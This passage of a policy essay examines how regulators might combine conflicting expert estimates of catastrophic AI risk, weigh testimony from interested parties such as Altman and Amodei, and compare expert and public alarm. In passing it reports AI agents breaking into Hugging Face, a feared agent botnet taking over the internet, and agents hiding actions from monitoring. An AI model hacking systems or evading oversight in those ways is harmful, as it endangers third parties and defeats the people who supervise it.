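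The rules also differ in whose answers affect the result most. If the most optimistic expert changes her answer from 0.1% to 0.001%, the mean stays at 11.7%, but the geometric mean falls to 0.5%. If she says 0%, the geometric mean falls to zero whatever the others think. If the most alarmed expert changes his answer from 30% to 60%, the mean rises to 21.7% and the median doesn't change. A regulator who uses the mean therefore gives the most influence to experts who see a large risk, while one who uses the geometric mean also gives a lot of influence to experts who see almost none.

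Real surveys have the same problem. Between the 2023 and 2024 rounds of the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. One official could report that researchers had become twice as worried, and another that they had hardly changed their minds. The median may exaggerate the change, because people tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the middle answer from 5% to 10%.

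If the regulator chooses which type of average to use after seeing the estimates, it can get the decision it wants. Choosing the type in advance prevents this only if the regulator also fixes who is on the panel. Adding a fourth expert who says 0.1% would lower the median from 5% to 2.55%, and the regulator could then allow the model's release.

### Giving more weight to better forecasters

Giving experts equal weight seems wasteful if some have much better records than others. A regulator could ask them for predictions that can be checked later, such as how often AI agents will escape from test environments in the next year, and give more weight to those who predict accurately. The Forecasting Research Institute already collects suitable data. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, describes how the institute asks AI specialists, experienced forecasters and the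 public for specific predictions and measures their accuracy over time.

In the example, suppose that the expert who said 0.1% has by far the best record, so the regulator gives her 70% of the weight. The expert who said 5% gets 20%, and the one who said 30% gets 10%:

0.7 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.07%

The result is still slightly above the 4% tolerance. Even a 10% chance that the most alarmed expert is right adds three percentage points, so the regulator would have to be very confident in the best forecaster to rely on her reassurance alone.

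That much confidence would be hard to justify, since accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risks. The choice of test questions also matters. A test on elections and oil prices would probably favour superforecasters, who see less risk from AI, while a test on AI progress might favour specialists, who see more.

Many of the people a regulator would consult also have no forecasting record. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that its participants are not forecasters with a history of accurate predictions. The study chose them because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. A regulator can ask specialists to describe how a model might cause harm, and ask people with good forecasting records to estimate how likely each step is. This would probably help more with the early steps than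 with the final one, from a serious failure to mass death, because nobody has a record of predicting that.

### Requiring safety on every credible estimate

A more cautious regulator could approve a model only if every credible estimate of the risk is within the tolerance. In the example, the 30% estimate alone would stop the release. The developer would then have to address the reason behind it. If the expert who said 30% thinks the model could copy itself to outside computers, the developer could try to show him that it can't, and he might lower his estimate to 2%.

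This approach depends on what counts as credible. Somebody in the 2023 survey answered 100%, and if that estimate were credible, no regulator could approve a model. Even if a regulator ignored the top quarter of answers in the 2024 survey, the highest remaining estimate would be at least 25%, because 26% of researchers put the risk at 25% or more.

The rule also makes the outcome depend on how many experts the regulator consults, because the highest estimate can rise but never fall as more are added. A regulator who asks 300 experts will probably refuse more models than one who asks three, even if the models are equally safe. It would be better to judge estimates by the reasons for them than by how extreme they are. An estimate could count as credible if the expert can describe how the harm would happen and other specialists can't find a step that is plainly impossible. A detailed argument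 for 30% might meet that standard, but an unexplained "100%" would not.

### Treating the probability as unknown

Experts may disagree because nobody can know how large the risk is. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as adding, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." If he is right, averaging his 10% with other people's guesses may only produce another guess that looks like a measurement.

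The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. A gambler at a roulette table faces a risk because he can calculate the odds. Under what economists now call Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) asks whether the chance of AI doing horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for an answer. Sunstein is the legal scholar who wanted experts to correct the public's fears, but on this question the experts may have no correct figure to offer.

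Some economists, including Milton Friedman, denied that this kind of uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices always reveal the probabilities they have in mind. Sunstein replies that one could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that wouldn't show that the probabilities have any basis.

Sunstein uses the term "bounded uncertainty" for cases between ordinary risk and complete uncertainty, where people know a range but nothing about where in the range the truth lies. Sometimes the range is enough to make a decision. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Similarly, if every expert's estimate were below 4%, the regulator in the example could approve the model without deciding who was right, but it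 can't do that when the estimates range from 0.1% to 30%.

One response is to treat every possibility as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, because lacking a reason to prefer one probability doesn't justify assuming they are all equal. The objection also applies to taking a simple average of the three experts' estimates, which treats each expert as equally likely to be right.

The regulator could also wait for more evidence, which makes sense if a few months of testing would narrow the range of estimates. But waiting has drawbacks, and a regulator that can't say how likely the harm is will struggle to calculate whether the delay is worth it.

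The best-known rule for choosing without probabilities is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two options. Under option A, you either get $100 or someone shoots you. Under option B, you either get $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favors B because its worst outcome, a slap on the wrist, is better than being shot.

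Gardiner took his conditions for using the rule from another philosopher, John Rawls. People must have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain by taking the chance, and find the worst outcome hard to accept. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic. A slightly better office assistant that could cause a catastrophe might meet all of these conditions, because few people would risk mass death for a small improvement in office work. A model that could cure several cancers would fail the second condition, because people care a great deal about that gain.

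Sunstein's main objection to maximin is that it ignores the size of the gains people give up. Paying a dollar to avoid a possible catastrophe would be an easy choice, but eliminating the worst outcomes from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth, and precautions can create uncertain dangers of their own. Suppose a technology could bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, with unknown probabilities. Under maximin, a government would ban it to avoid a loss that Sunstein thinks it could reasonably treat as minor.

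A society that followed maximin everywhere could ruin itself. If it spent heavily to prevent every catastrophe whose probability it didn't know, it might have nothing left for dangers that were slightly less terrible but 90% likely. Sunstein also notes that earlier writers recommended maximin for nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and he thinks those examples now look badly out of date.

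He rejects another common objection, that only people with unlimited risk aversion would use maximin. The criticism would be fair if someone gave up great wealth to avoid what she knew was a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, but under Knightian uncertainty she doesn't know the probability. He takes more seriously the objection that complete uncertainty is rare, because regulators can usually at least give a range for the probability.

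In the end, Sunstein defends a limited use of the rule. He thinks it makes most sense when one option's worst outcome is much worse than the other's, their best outcomes are not hugely different, and the cautious choice doesn't require giving up too much. If a catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be unwise, he thinks strong precautions are reasonable, and he includes AI among his examples. He accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions.

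For the cancer model, these conditions support a short delay more than a permanent ban. A ban would lose the cures, whereas six months of extra testing would lose much less and might rule out some of the worst outcomes. However, if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model anyway, maximin gives the regulator no reason to prefer either approving this one or withholding approval, because the worst outcome is extinction in both cases.

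### Which of these choices need public authority

Specialists should decide whether several estimates refer to the same harm, and whether experts who agree reached their views independently or all relied on the same paper. They can also check forecasting records, look for impossible steps in arguments, and calculate averages correctly. This will reduce some disagreements. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

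Choosing between the mean, the median and the geometric mean is only partly technical. Mathematics can show how each rule behaves, but the choice also determines which mistakes the regulator will make more often. Suppose that it tries out two rules on 100 AI models, of which 10 are dangerous (again, the numbers are invented):

| Rule | Dangerous models stopped | Harmless models stopped |
|---|---|---|
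| Mean | 9 of 10 | 40 of 90 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 6 of 10 | 10 of 90 |

By using the mean, the regulator would stop three more dangerous models and 30 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if releasing one dangerous model is worse than losing the benefits of ten harmless ones. The two testers in the earlier example disagreed over the same kind of value judgment. Nobody can run such a trial for extinction, but a regulator could run one for smaller harms, such as successful hacking, and show the results to the people who have to choose.

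The other options involve similar judgments. Specialists can say whether a 30% estimate rests on a possible chain of events, but someone has to decide how strong an argument must be to delay a release. Weighting experts by their track records requires deciding how much to trust success on small questions as a guide to enormous ones. And a regulator who treats the probability as unknown has to decide how much benefit people should give up for protection against a disaster that may never come.

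An elected legislature, or a body that answers to one, should therefore choose the rule for combining the experts' estimates. It should do so before the experts give their estimates for a particular model, so that nobody can pick the average that produces the answer they prefer. The legislature needs to say how many harmless models it would hold back to stop one dangerous one. Specialists can then recommend the rule that comes closest to that trade-off, so legislators don't need to understand the geometric mean of the odds.

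## How to weigh testimony from people with a stake in the outcome

A legislature can choose a sound rule for combining expert estimates and still get a poor answer if the experts gain from the estimates they give. This is hard to avoid for AI because many of the best-informed experts work for developers. A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or ideological stake that could bias a person's judgment or testimony. Someone with a conflict may give biased testimony sincerely, because people easily come to believe what suits them.

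### Which way each interest pushes

| Witness | Reasons to play down catastrophic risk | Reasons to stress it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Avoid rules, delays and lawsuits | Win rules that burden rivals, or advertise how powerful their products are |
| Developers' employees | Protect their salaries, shares and friendships at work | Gain influence for their own safety teams |
| Academics | Keep company grants and access to computing power | Attract grants for safety research |
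| Safety researchers and campaigners | Keep access to companies' models and staff | Keep donors who give priority to preventing catastrophe |
| Investors | Protect companies that rules would slow down | Protect large companies they already own from new competitors |
| Companies that publish open models, which anyone can download and modify | Avoid limits on publishing | Argue that defenders need open models |

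Almost all of these witnesses have incentives in both directions, so a regulator can't tell from someone's job alone which way the testimony leans. Political spending is a better guide. *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) reports that tech workers and unions launched a $5 million super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, to counter more than $100 million from Silicon Valley behind pro-AI candidates. The British magazine New Humanist describes a 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups critical of corporate lobbying, which found that industry pressure had weakened the EU's Code of Practice. The magazine also says that lobbying by OpenAI and industry groups helped defeat a 2024 California bill on catastrophic harm from AI, although four in five Americans supported the bill.

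If most of the AI industry's political spending goes toward opposing regulation, the industry as a whole is probably not exaggerating the danger in order to be regulated. But a single company still might be, and Anthropic has supported more regulation than most AI companies.

Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the industry instead of the public. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which problems governments discuss), thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academics. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Their answers show what informed people have noticed, but not how often capture happens.

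There is some evidence that academics have a stake too. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. It found that in computer science departments at four leading North American universities, more than half of the AI faculty whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. This doesn't prove that the money changed anyone's conclusions, since a company may fund a professor because she already agrees with it. But a regulator who replaces company scientists with professors may not remove the conflict of interest.

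### How much to discount a warning

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is high-risk and a 90% chance that it is low-risk. A witness then warns that the risk is high. All the numbers in this example are invented. If the risk really is high, the witness would give this warning 90% of the time. How far the regulator should believe the warning depends on f, the chance that the same witness would have given it even if the risk were low:

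P(high risk, given the warning) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + f × 0.9)

| Witness | Chance of a warning if the risk is low (f) | Regulator's belief that the risk is high after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 20% | 33% |
| Gains from warning | 60% | 14% |
| Loses from warning | 5% | 67% |

The warning from the witness who gains by it is weak evidence, but it still raises the regulator's belief that the risk is high from 10% to 14%. It would have no effect only if the witness were just as likely to warn when the risk was low as when it was high. The regulator would have to think the witness was more likely to warn when the risk was low to treat the warning as evidence of safety.

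Regulators should discount reassurance too when it comes from someone who loses by warning, because she may keep quiet even when the risk is high. Suppose the regulator starts with a 10% belief that the risk is high, and she would warn only 30% of the time if it were. Her warning would still raise that belief to 40%, but her reassurance would lower it only to about 8%, while reassurance from the witness with no stake would lower it to about 1%. A regulator should therefore give little weight to a developer's statement that its own model is safe.

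More witnesses help only if they add new evidence. Two witnesses with no stake who reached their views independently would together raise the regulator's belief to 69%, but if one had copied the other, it would stay at 33%. About seven independent warnings from people who gain by giving them would carry as much weight as one from a person who loses by it.

Nobody knows these percentages for a real witness, but the calculation is still useful because it leads the regulator to ask what the witness would have said if the risk were low.

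### Altman in Washington and New York

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI models. When a senator asked about his pay, he said he had no equity in OpenAI. The disclosure was relevant, but he still had a stake because his influence depended on the company. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier and led the market, so a licence could have been harder for its challengers to get. The following month, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act.

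When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead. This position fitted OpenAI's lobbying better than his earlier testimony had. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, such as stronger Chinese competition. But by then OpenAI also had more to lose from a licensing requirement, and his testimony alone can't show which mattered more.

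On 23 September 2026, Altman told the UN Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reports that he also wanted governments accountable to their people, rather than labs in San Francisco, to shape the most important decisions. His renewed alarm could be a response to new evidence, since OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. But the incident also gave him a motive to sound alarmed, because a company whose models have just hacked someone may find it less embarrassing to say that AI is becoming hard to control than to say that its own precautions were poor.

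Amodei told the council that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) lists his requests, including common testing standards, international reporting of serious incidents, and agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons. Most of these measures would be a small burden on Anthropic if it already tests its models and reports incidents, and a larger one if it has to wait for outsiders to verify the results.

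Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said that his company had used a Chinese AI model to defend itself against an attack because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. He also said that the world needed open-source AI to defend itself. Hugging Face distributes open models, so this conclusion was good for its business. But he was also describing an attack on his own company, and investigators could check its records to see which tools had worked.

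The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes two speakers who don't run AI companies. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on the technology, called the dangers "real and imminent". He comes closer to having no stake, although his panel matters more if the danger is large. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued against an international regulator and said that governments can't govern technology they don't understand. He also had a stake, because he represented a government that wants to lead in AI.

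### Amodei's essays

Eleven days before the UN meeting, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of such agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

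The essay proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Amodei writes that his support for regulation gets Anthropic accused of hype and regulatory capture. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that observers expected the listing to value the company at more than $2 trillion. Talk of catastrophe might scare investors away or persuade them that Anthropic's product is extraordinarily powerful.

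President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers with the economist George Stigler's theory that industries usually obtain regulation and use it for their own benefit. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants an antitrust exemption so that companies can agree to limit progress. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that this would protect Anthropic from newcomers.

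Whether regulation would favor the largest developers depends on the rule. Suppose every developer had to pay $20 million a year for audits (an invented figure). That would be 0.04% of a $50 billion budget and 20% of a $100 million budget. A law that copied Anthropic's own internal rule would have a different effect. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic bars any new model that advances the frontier from helping to develop future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. If the law covered only models that advanced the frontier, it would slow the leading company first and give its rivals time to catch up.

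In 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller, Dario Amodei told the Senate Judiciary Committee that people could misuse AI on a grand scale, and he recommended a system of testing and auditing. Such early warnings make it less likely that he invented the danger to sell shares. But Anthropic had built its reputation on safety, so it already had something to gain from them. His consistency since then doesn't rule out bias, because he may have been biased from the start.

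Actions that cost money are better evidence of sincerity than statements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Freedom Bunker reports that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Google had released four new models since mid-October, so the delay probably had a commercial cost. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi finds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't. He also notes that Amodei opposes a federal law that would broadly override state rules, which a company looking for a single lenient rule would normally welcome.

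These losses make it less likely that Amodei would be warning if he thought the risk was low, so his f in the example is probably below 60%. But a six-week delay also brings good publicity before a share sale, so a regulator shouldn't assume he only loses by warning. And even if he is honest about the botnet, his forecast of 6 to 12 months can still be wrong.

Amodei's critics also have stakes in the outcome. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up and complains that the plan would let established companies write the rules and shut others out. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Chinese state media objected that the plan would preserve American dominance. A regulator who discounts Amodei's warning because of his shares should also discount these critics' objections.

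### Employees who signed, stayed or left

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and so advance faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could slow that process if necessary.

The signatories gave their employers, and many also gave their job titles. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved on the first day, lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Almost half, 533, worked for Anthropic, whose chief executive had also signed. Another 330 worked for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage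 risks*.

The letter carries some weight because employees with shares could lose money if development slowed. But the signatories didn't ask for a slowdown, and OpenAI and Anthropic both responded favourably, so their staff probably risked little by signing. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, also points out that the government had spent the previous two months restricting models under few published rules. Companies in that position might want a predictable system even if they thought catastrophe unlikely.

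In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi praises the letter's organisers for asking only for preparation, avoiding the word "pause" and not spelling out the threat to human survival. These choices let people sign without agreeing on how large the risk is. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% could sign alongside one who puts it at 50%, so a regulator can't derive a risk estimate from the letter.

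Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that agreement among bitter rivals was a warning to take seriously. Rivals' agreement is good evidence when they have opposite interests, as when a company admits that its competitor's model is safe. It is weaker evidence here because all the companies could benefit from a rule that slowed everyone equally. The signatories also read much of the same research, so they offer far fewer than a thousand independent opinions.

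Jacob Coxon, the researcher who publicly resigned from Anthropic in September, had signed the letter. So had Evan Hubinger, who echoed Coxon's warning but stayed at the company.

A researcher who resigns gives up a salary and perhaps shares, so his warning is unlikely to be a sales pitch. He may still exaggerate because he wants attention, has fallen out with colleagues or hopes to work for a campaign. The public also hears about the one who leaves but not the hundreds who stay, some of whom may have seen the same evidence and found it less alarming.

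Hubinger depends on Anthropic for his pay, which would normally make him reluctant to alarm people. But Anthropic says publicly that the risk is serious, and he leads a team that looks for weaknesses in its safety methods, so his warning suits both his employer and his own work. The same warning would be stronger evidence if it came from someone whose company dismissed the danger.

Some employees may stay silent about risk because they aren't allowed to speak. The Hill reported that in 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to outsiders. They asked companies not to forbid criticism about risk. As long as such agreements exist, a regulator should treat the silence of people who signed them as weak evidence that they have no concerns.

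### Why a stake does not refute a claim

Peter Thiel has invested in several AI companies, including OpenAI, and warns that fear could lead governments to regulate AI too heavily. When researchers proposed an international system in 2024 to monitor the computing power that developers use for training, Thiel called it a blueprint for totalitarianism. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but New Humanist points out that the researchers had also warned that their system could infringe on civil liberties and entrench authoritarian governments. Because they had an interest in making their proposal look good, their admission supports part of Thiel's complaint.

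A stake affects how far to trust someone's word, and it matters most when there is no other evidence. Others who repeat a developer's published test will get the same result whether or not the developer wanted it. Amodei's account of the Hugging Face attack relies on an investigation by the evaluators at METR, and a regulator can read their report. His forecast about the botnet relies much more on his own judgment, so his shares in Anthropic should count against him there.

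A regulator who refused to listen to anyone with a stake would, to be consistent, have to exclude the sceptics too, because they also have stakes. A regulator who dismissed developers' warnings as marketing and their reassurances as self-protection would learn nothing from either.

### Remedies and how they fail

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. A regulator could require every witness to list their shares, grants, recent employers and donors, and what their organisation has lobbied for. Listing lobbying positions would have let senators in 2023 compare Altman's support for licensing with OpenAI's position in Brussels. But listeners must still work out how much to discount the testimony, and they do this badly. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers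 earned more if the estimates were high. When these advisers had to disclose that incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

Recusal means that people with a stake take no part in the decision. It works well for votes, since no employee of a developer should help decide whether to release that developer's model or a competitor's. Barring such people from testifying, however, would remove much of the relevant knowledge. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and a hearing that excluded everyone like them would lose the people who had seen the unreleased models. Recusal rules based on share ownership also would not cover a witness who has spent twenty years predicting or denying catastrophe and would find it humiliating to be wrong.

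Cross-examination lets a questioner challenge the witness directly, for example by asking Amodei which of his proposals would cost Anthropic more than its rivals, or Altman what evidence had changed his mind since 2025. It fails when the questioners know too little to recognise an evasive answer, or when everyone at the hearing has the same interest. If only large developers take part, they might not ask what a rule would do to small ones.

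A regulator with independent access to the models doesn't have to take the company's word for what they do. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and Altman has promised to admit evaluators too. But evaluators can acquire stakes of their own. The American Conservative claims that METR gets part of its funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Whether or not these claims are true, evaluators are safer from pressure if a public body chooses them and pays them from a levy on all developers. That body would need oversight too, and Le Pogam complains that Amodei doesn't say how to keep the officials in check.

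A regulator can also hear opposing experts, so that each side looks for the other's mistakes. But a hearing with one expert on each side makes a question look balanced even if 95 out of 100 specialists agree. Companies with enough money can keep finding experts to dispute a result, as tobacco companies did with the link between smoking and cancer. The regulator should therefore pick the experts itself and say how common each view is in the field.

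These remedies work better together. If a developer warns that its agents might hide their actions from monitoring, the regulator can send evaluators to test the claim and have an opposing expert check their methods. If the result holds up, the developer's motives no longer matter. Nobody can test whether such a failure would lead to mass death, so on that question the regulator still has to rely on judgment, and should give more weight to people who gain nothing by their answer.

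## What changes when experts are more alarmed than the public

In the disputes over nuclear power, Love Canal and asbestos, the public was frightened and most experts were calm. Technocrats could argue that deferring to experts would prevent needless rules, and democrats could argue that deferring to the public would protect against dangers that officials had played down. With AI, the positions seem to be reversed. Some of the people who know the technology best think it could kill everyone, while few voters name it among their main concerns. If experts really are more alarmed, technocrats and democrats may each have to support policies they would normally oppose.

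### Whether the experts are more alarmed

Comparing experts' estimates of AI risk with the public's is fair only if both groups answered the same question. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that people in the AI industry use "p(doom)" for their best guess at the chance of an AI catastrophe, but some mean human extinction and others include lesser disasters. An engineer's 10% and a voter's 10% may therefore refer to different events.

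Researchers have put the same questions to experts and the public in at least four surveys. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) describes the Pew Research Center's 2024 surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts who had written or presented work for AI conferences. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) is a preprint of a study published in *AI & Society* in 2026. In that study, 119 academic AI experts, mostly in Germany and the Netherlands, and 1,100 members of the German public rated statements about what AI might do within ten years. Zero is the midpoint of the rating scale, so the ratings are not probabilities, and a negative score means that a group thought the event unlikely on balance.

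*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the probabilities that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave in May and June 2026. The institute's 2022 tournament had also asked all three groups about extinction.

| Question | Experts | Public | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% | McClain and colleagues |
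| AI destroys humanity within ten years | −76 | −20 | *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* |
| Humans can no longer control AI within ten years | −24 | +18 | Same |
| Criminals misuse AI within ten years | +91 | +68 | Same |
| AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 (median) | 62% | 35% | *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* |
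| AI causes human extinction by 2100 (median) | 3% | 2% | 2022 tournament |

The public is more worried about AI in general, and more likely to think people will lose control of it within ten years. The experts consider criminal misuse and deadly or very costly events more likely than the public does. The clearest reversal is on the 50-death question. The superforecasters' median was 70%, even further from the public's than the experts' was. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. But many plane crashes kill more than 50 people, so we can't infer much about catastrophic risk from these answers.

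The evidence that experts are more alarmed than the public about extinction is weak. Only 29 AI experts answered that question in the tournament, and their median was one percentage point above the public's. The public's median was in turn higher than the superforecasters', which was 0.38%. The public's answers also depended heavily on how the question was asked. When the organisers asked about extinction from any cause, the median was 5% among people who answered in percentages, but less than one in ten million among people who answered in odds and saw examples of very rare events.

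The German study seems to point the other way, but it covers only the next ten years. The specialists in the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.02% by 2030 and 3% by 2100, so an expert can think extinction is very unlikely in the near term and still worry about it. Members of the public make the same distinction. In an April 2023 Rethink Priorities poll of 2,444 US adults, 66% thought extinction from AI "not at all likely" within ten years, but only 46% thought so for the next 50.

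The German participants also rated how risky each event would be, and the experts gave AI that destroys humanity a lower risk score (31) than AI that writes scientific articles by itself (42). Presumably they scored extinction lower because they thought it was unlikely. A regulator who saw only the risk scores might conclude that these academics worry more about AI-written articles than about human extinction.

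People who work on AI safety are more alarmed than other experts. In a February 2026 survey of 59 attendees before a summit on existential risk, the median answer was a 25% chance of extinction or permanent loss of human power by 2100. These people chose their field partly because the danger worried them. The gap between them and the public may still be modest, since the median American in the survey Elsey and Moss mention gave about 15% for extinction alone.

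Experts are more alarmed than the public about AI disasters of moderate size, and safety specialists are probably more alarmed about extinction too. AI experts in general are not more alarmed than the public about their technology.

### Why experts can be both more hopeful and more worried

The same institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts but only 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years. Yet a few weeks later, the panel's experts gave a deadly or very costly AI event almost twice the probability that the public did.

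These answers fit together if experts expect AI to become more powerful than the public does. The panel rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The experts' average was 8.06 and the public's was 7.25. The median expert thought that by 2030 an AI system would succeed four times out of five at programming tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median member of the public thought this would happen by 2037.

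Beliefs about the pace of progress make a large difference to estimates of catastrophe. The institute asked for the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. For the years to 2100, the median expert said 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Imagine that a teacher and an engineer both accept these two figures and, for simplicity, ignore anything in between. The teacher thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress and the engineer thinks there is a 60% chance (these weights are invented):

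Teacher: 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%

Engineer: 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%

The engineer's estimate of the risk of catastrophe is more than twice the teacher's, but the two people disagree only about how fast AI will improve. A regulator can check who is right about that within a few years, long before anyone could check the estimates themselves.

One early result suggests that both groups underestimate how fast AI is improving. The survey asked how long a task AI would be able to complete at the same success rate by the end of 2026. The median answer was 3 hours among the public and 3.4 hours among experts. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluators at METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could already complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

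### What technocrats would have to accept

Suppose experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, the public puts it at 1%, and both would accept 2%. Voters would see no need for a new rule, but a technocrat would have to impose one anyway.

Consistent technocrats have always accepted that they should defer to experts even when experts are more worried than the public. Sunstein complained that the public worried too little about radon as well as too much about toxic waste, and Breyer wanted to move money towards neglected hazards. Someone who trusted experts when they were calm about asbestos needs a reason specific to AI to stop trusting them when they are alarmed about it. He might reasonably say that nobody knows enough to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, but then he can't rely on experts who call the danger negligible either.

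A strict rule that voters consider pointless may not last. American regulators required most new cars of the 1974 model year to have a device that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Safety experts had good evidence that belts saved lives, but drivers hated the device, and by the end of 1974 Congress had barred regulators from requiring it. The legislature that created Breyer's insulated agency could overrule it too. Technocrats who want strict rules on AI therefore have a practical reason to persuade the public, even if they think its opinion shouldn't count.

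Experts may have less persuading to do than the gap between their risk estimates and the public's suggests. In the Pew surveys, about six in ten US adults and 56% of experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate too much. People who tolerate very little risk can want strict rules even if they don't think disaster is likely.

### Whether public calm binds a democratic regulator

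For those who want regulation to be democratic, the answer depends on why the public is less alarmed than experts. One voter may think that AI could not possibly kill anyone. Another may believe the experts' 5% estimate and still want the technology because her daughter has an incurable disease. A democratic regulator may disregard the first voter's mistake but has to take the second voter's risk tolerance seriously.

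Some of the public's calm may not reflect much thought. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives, and underestimate exponential growth. If the length of task an AI system can handle starts at one hour and doubles every four months, it will reach 64 hours after two years. Someone who saw it rise from one hour to two, and expects another hour every four months, will predict only seven hours.

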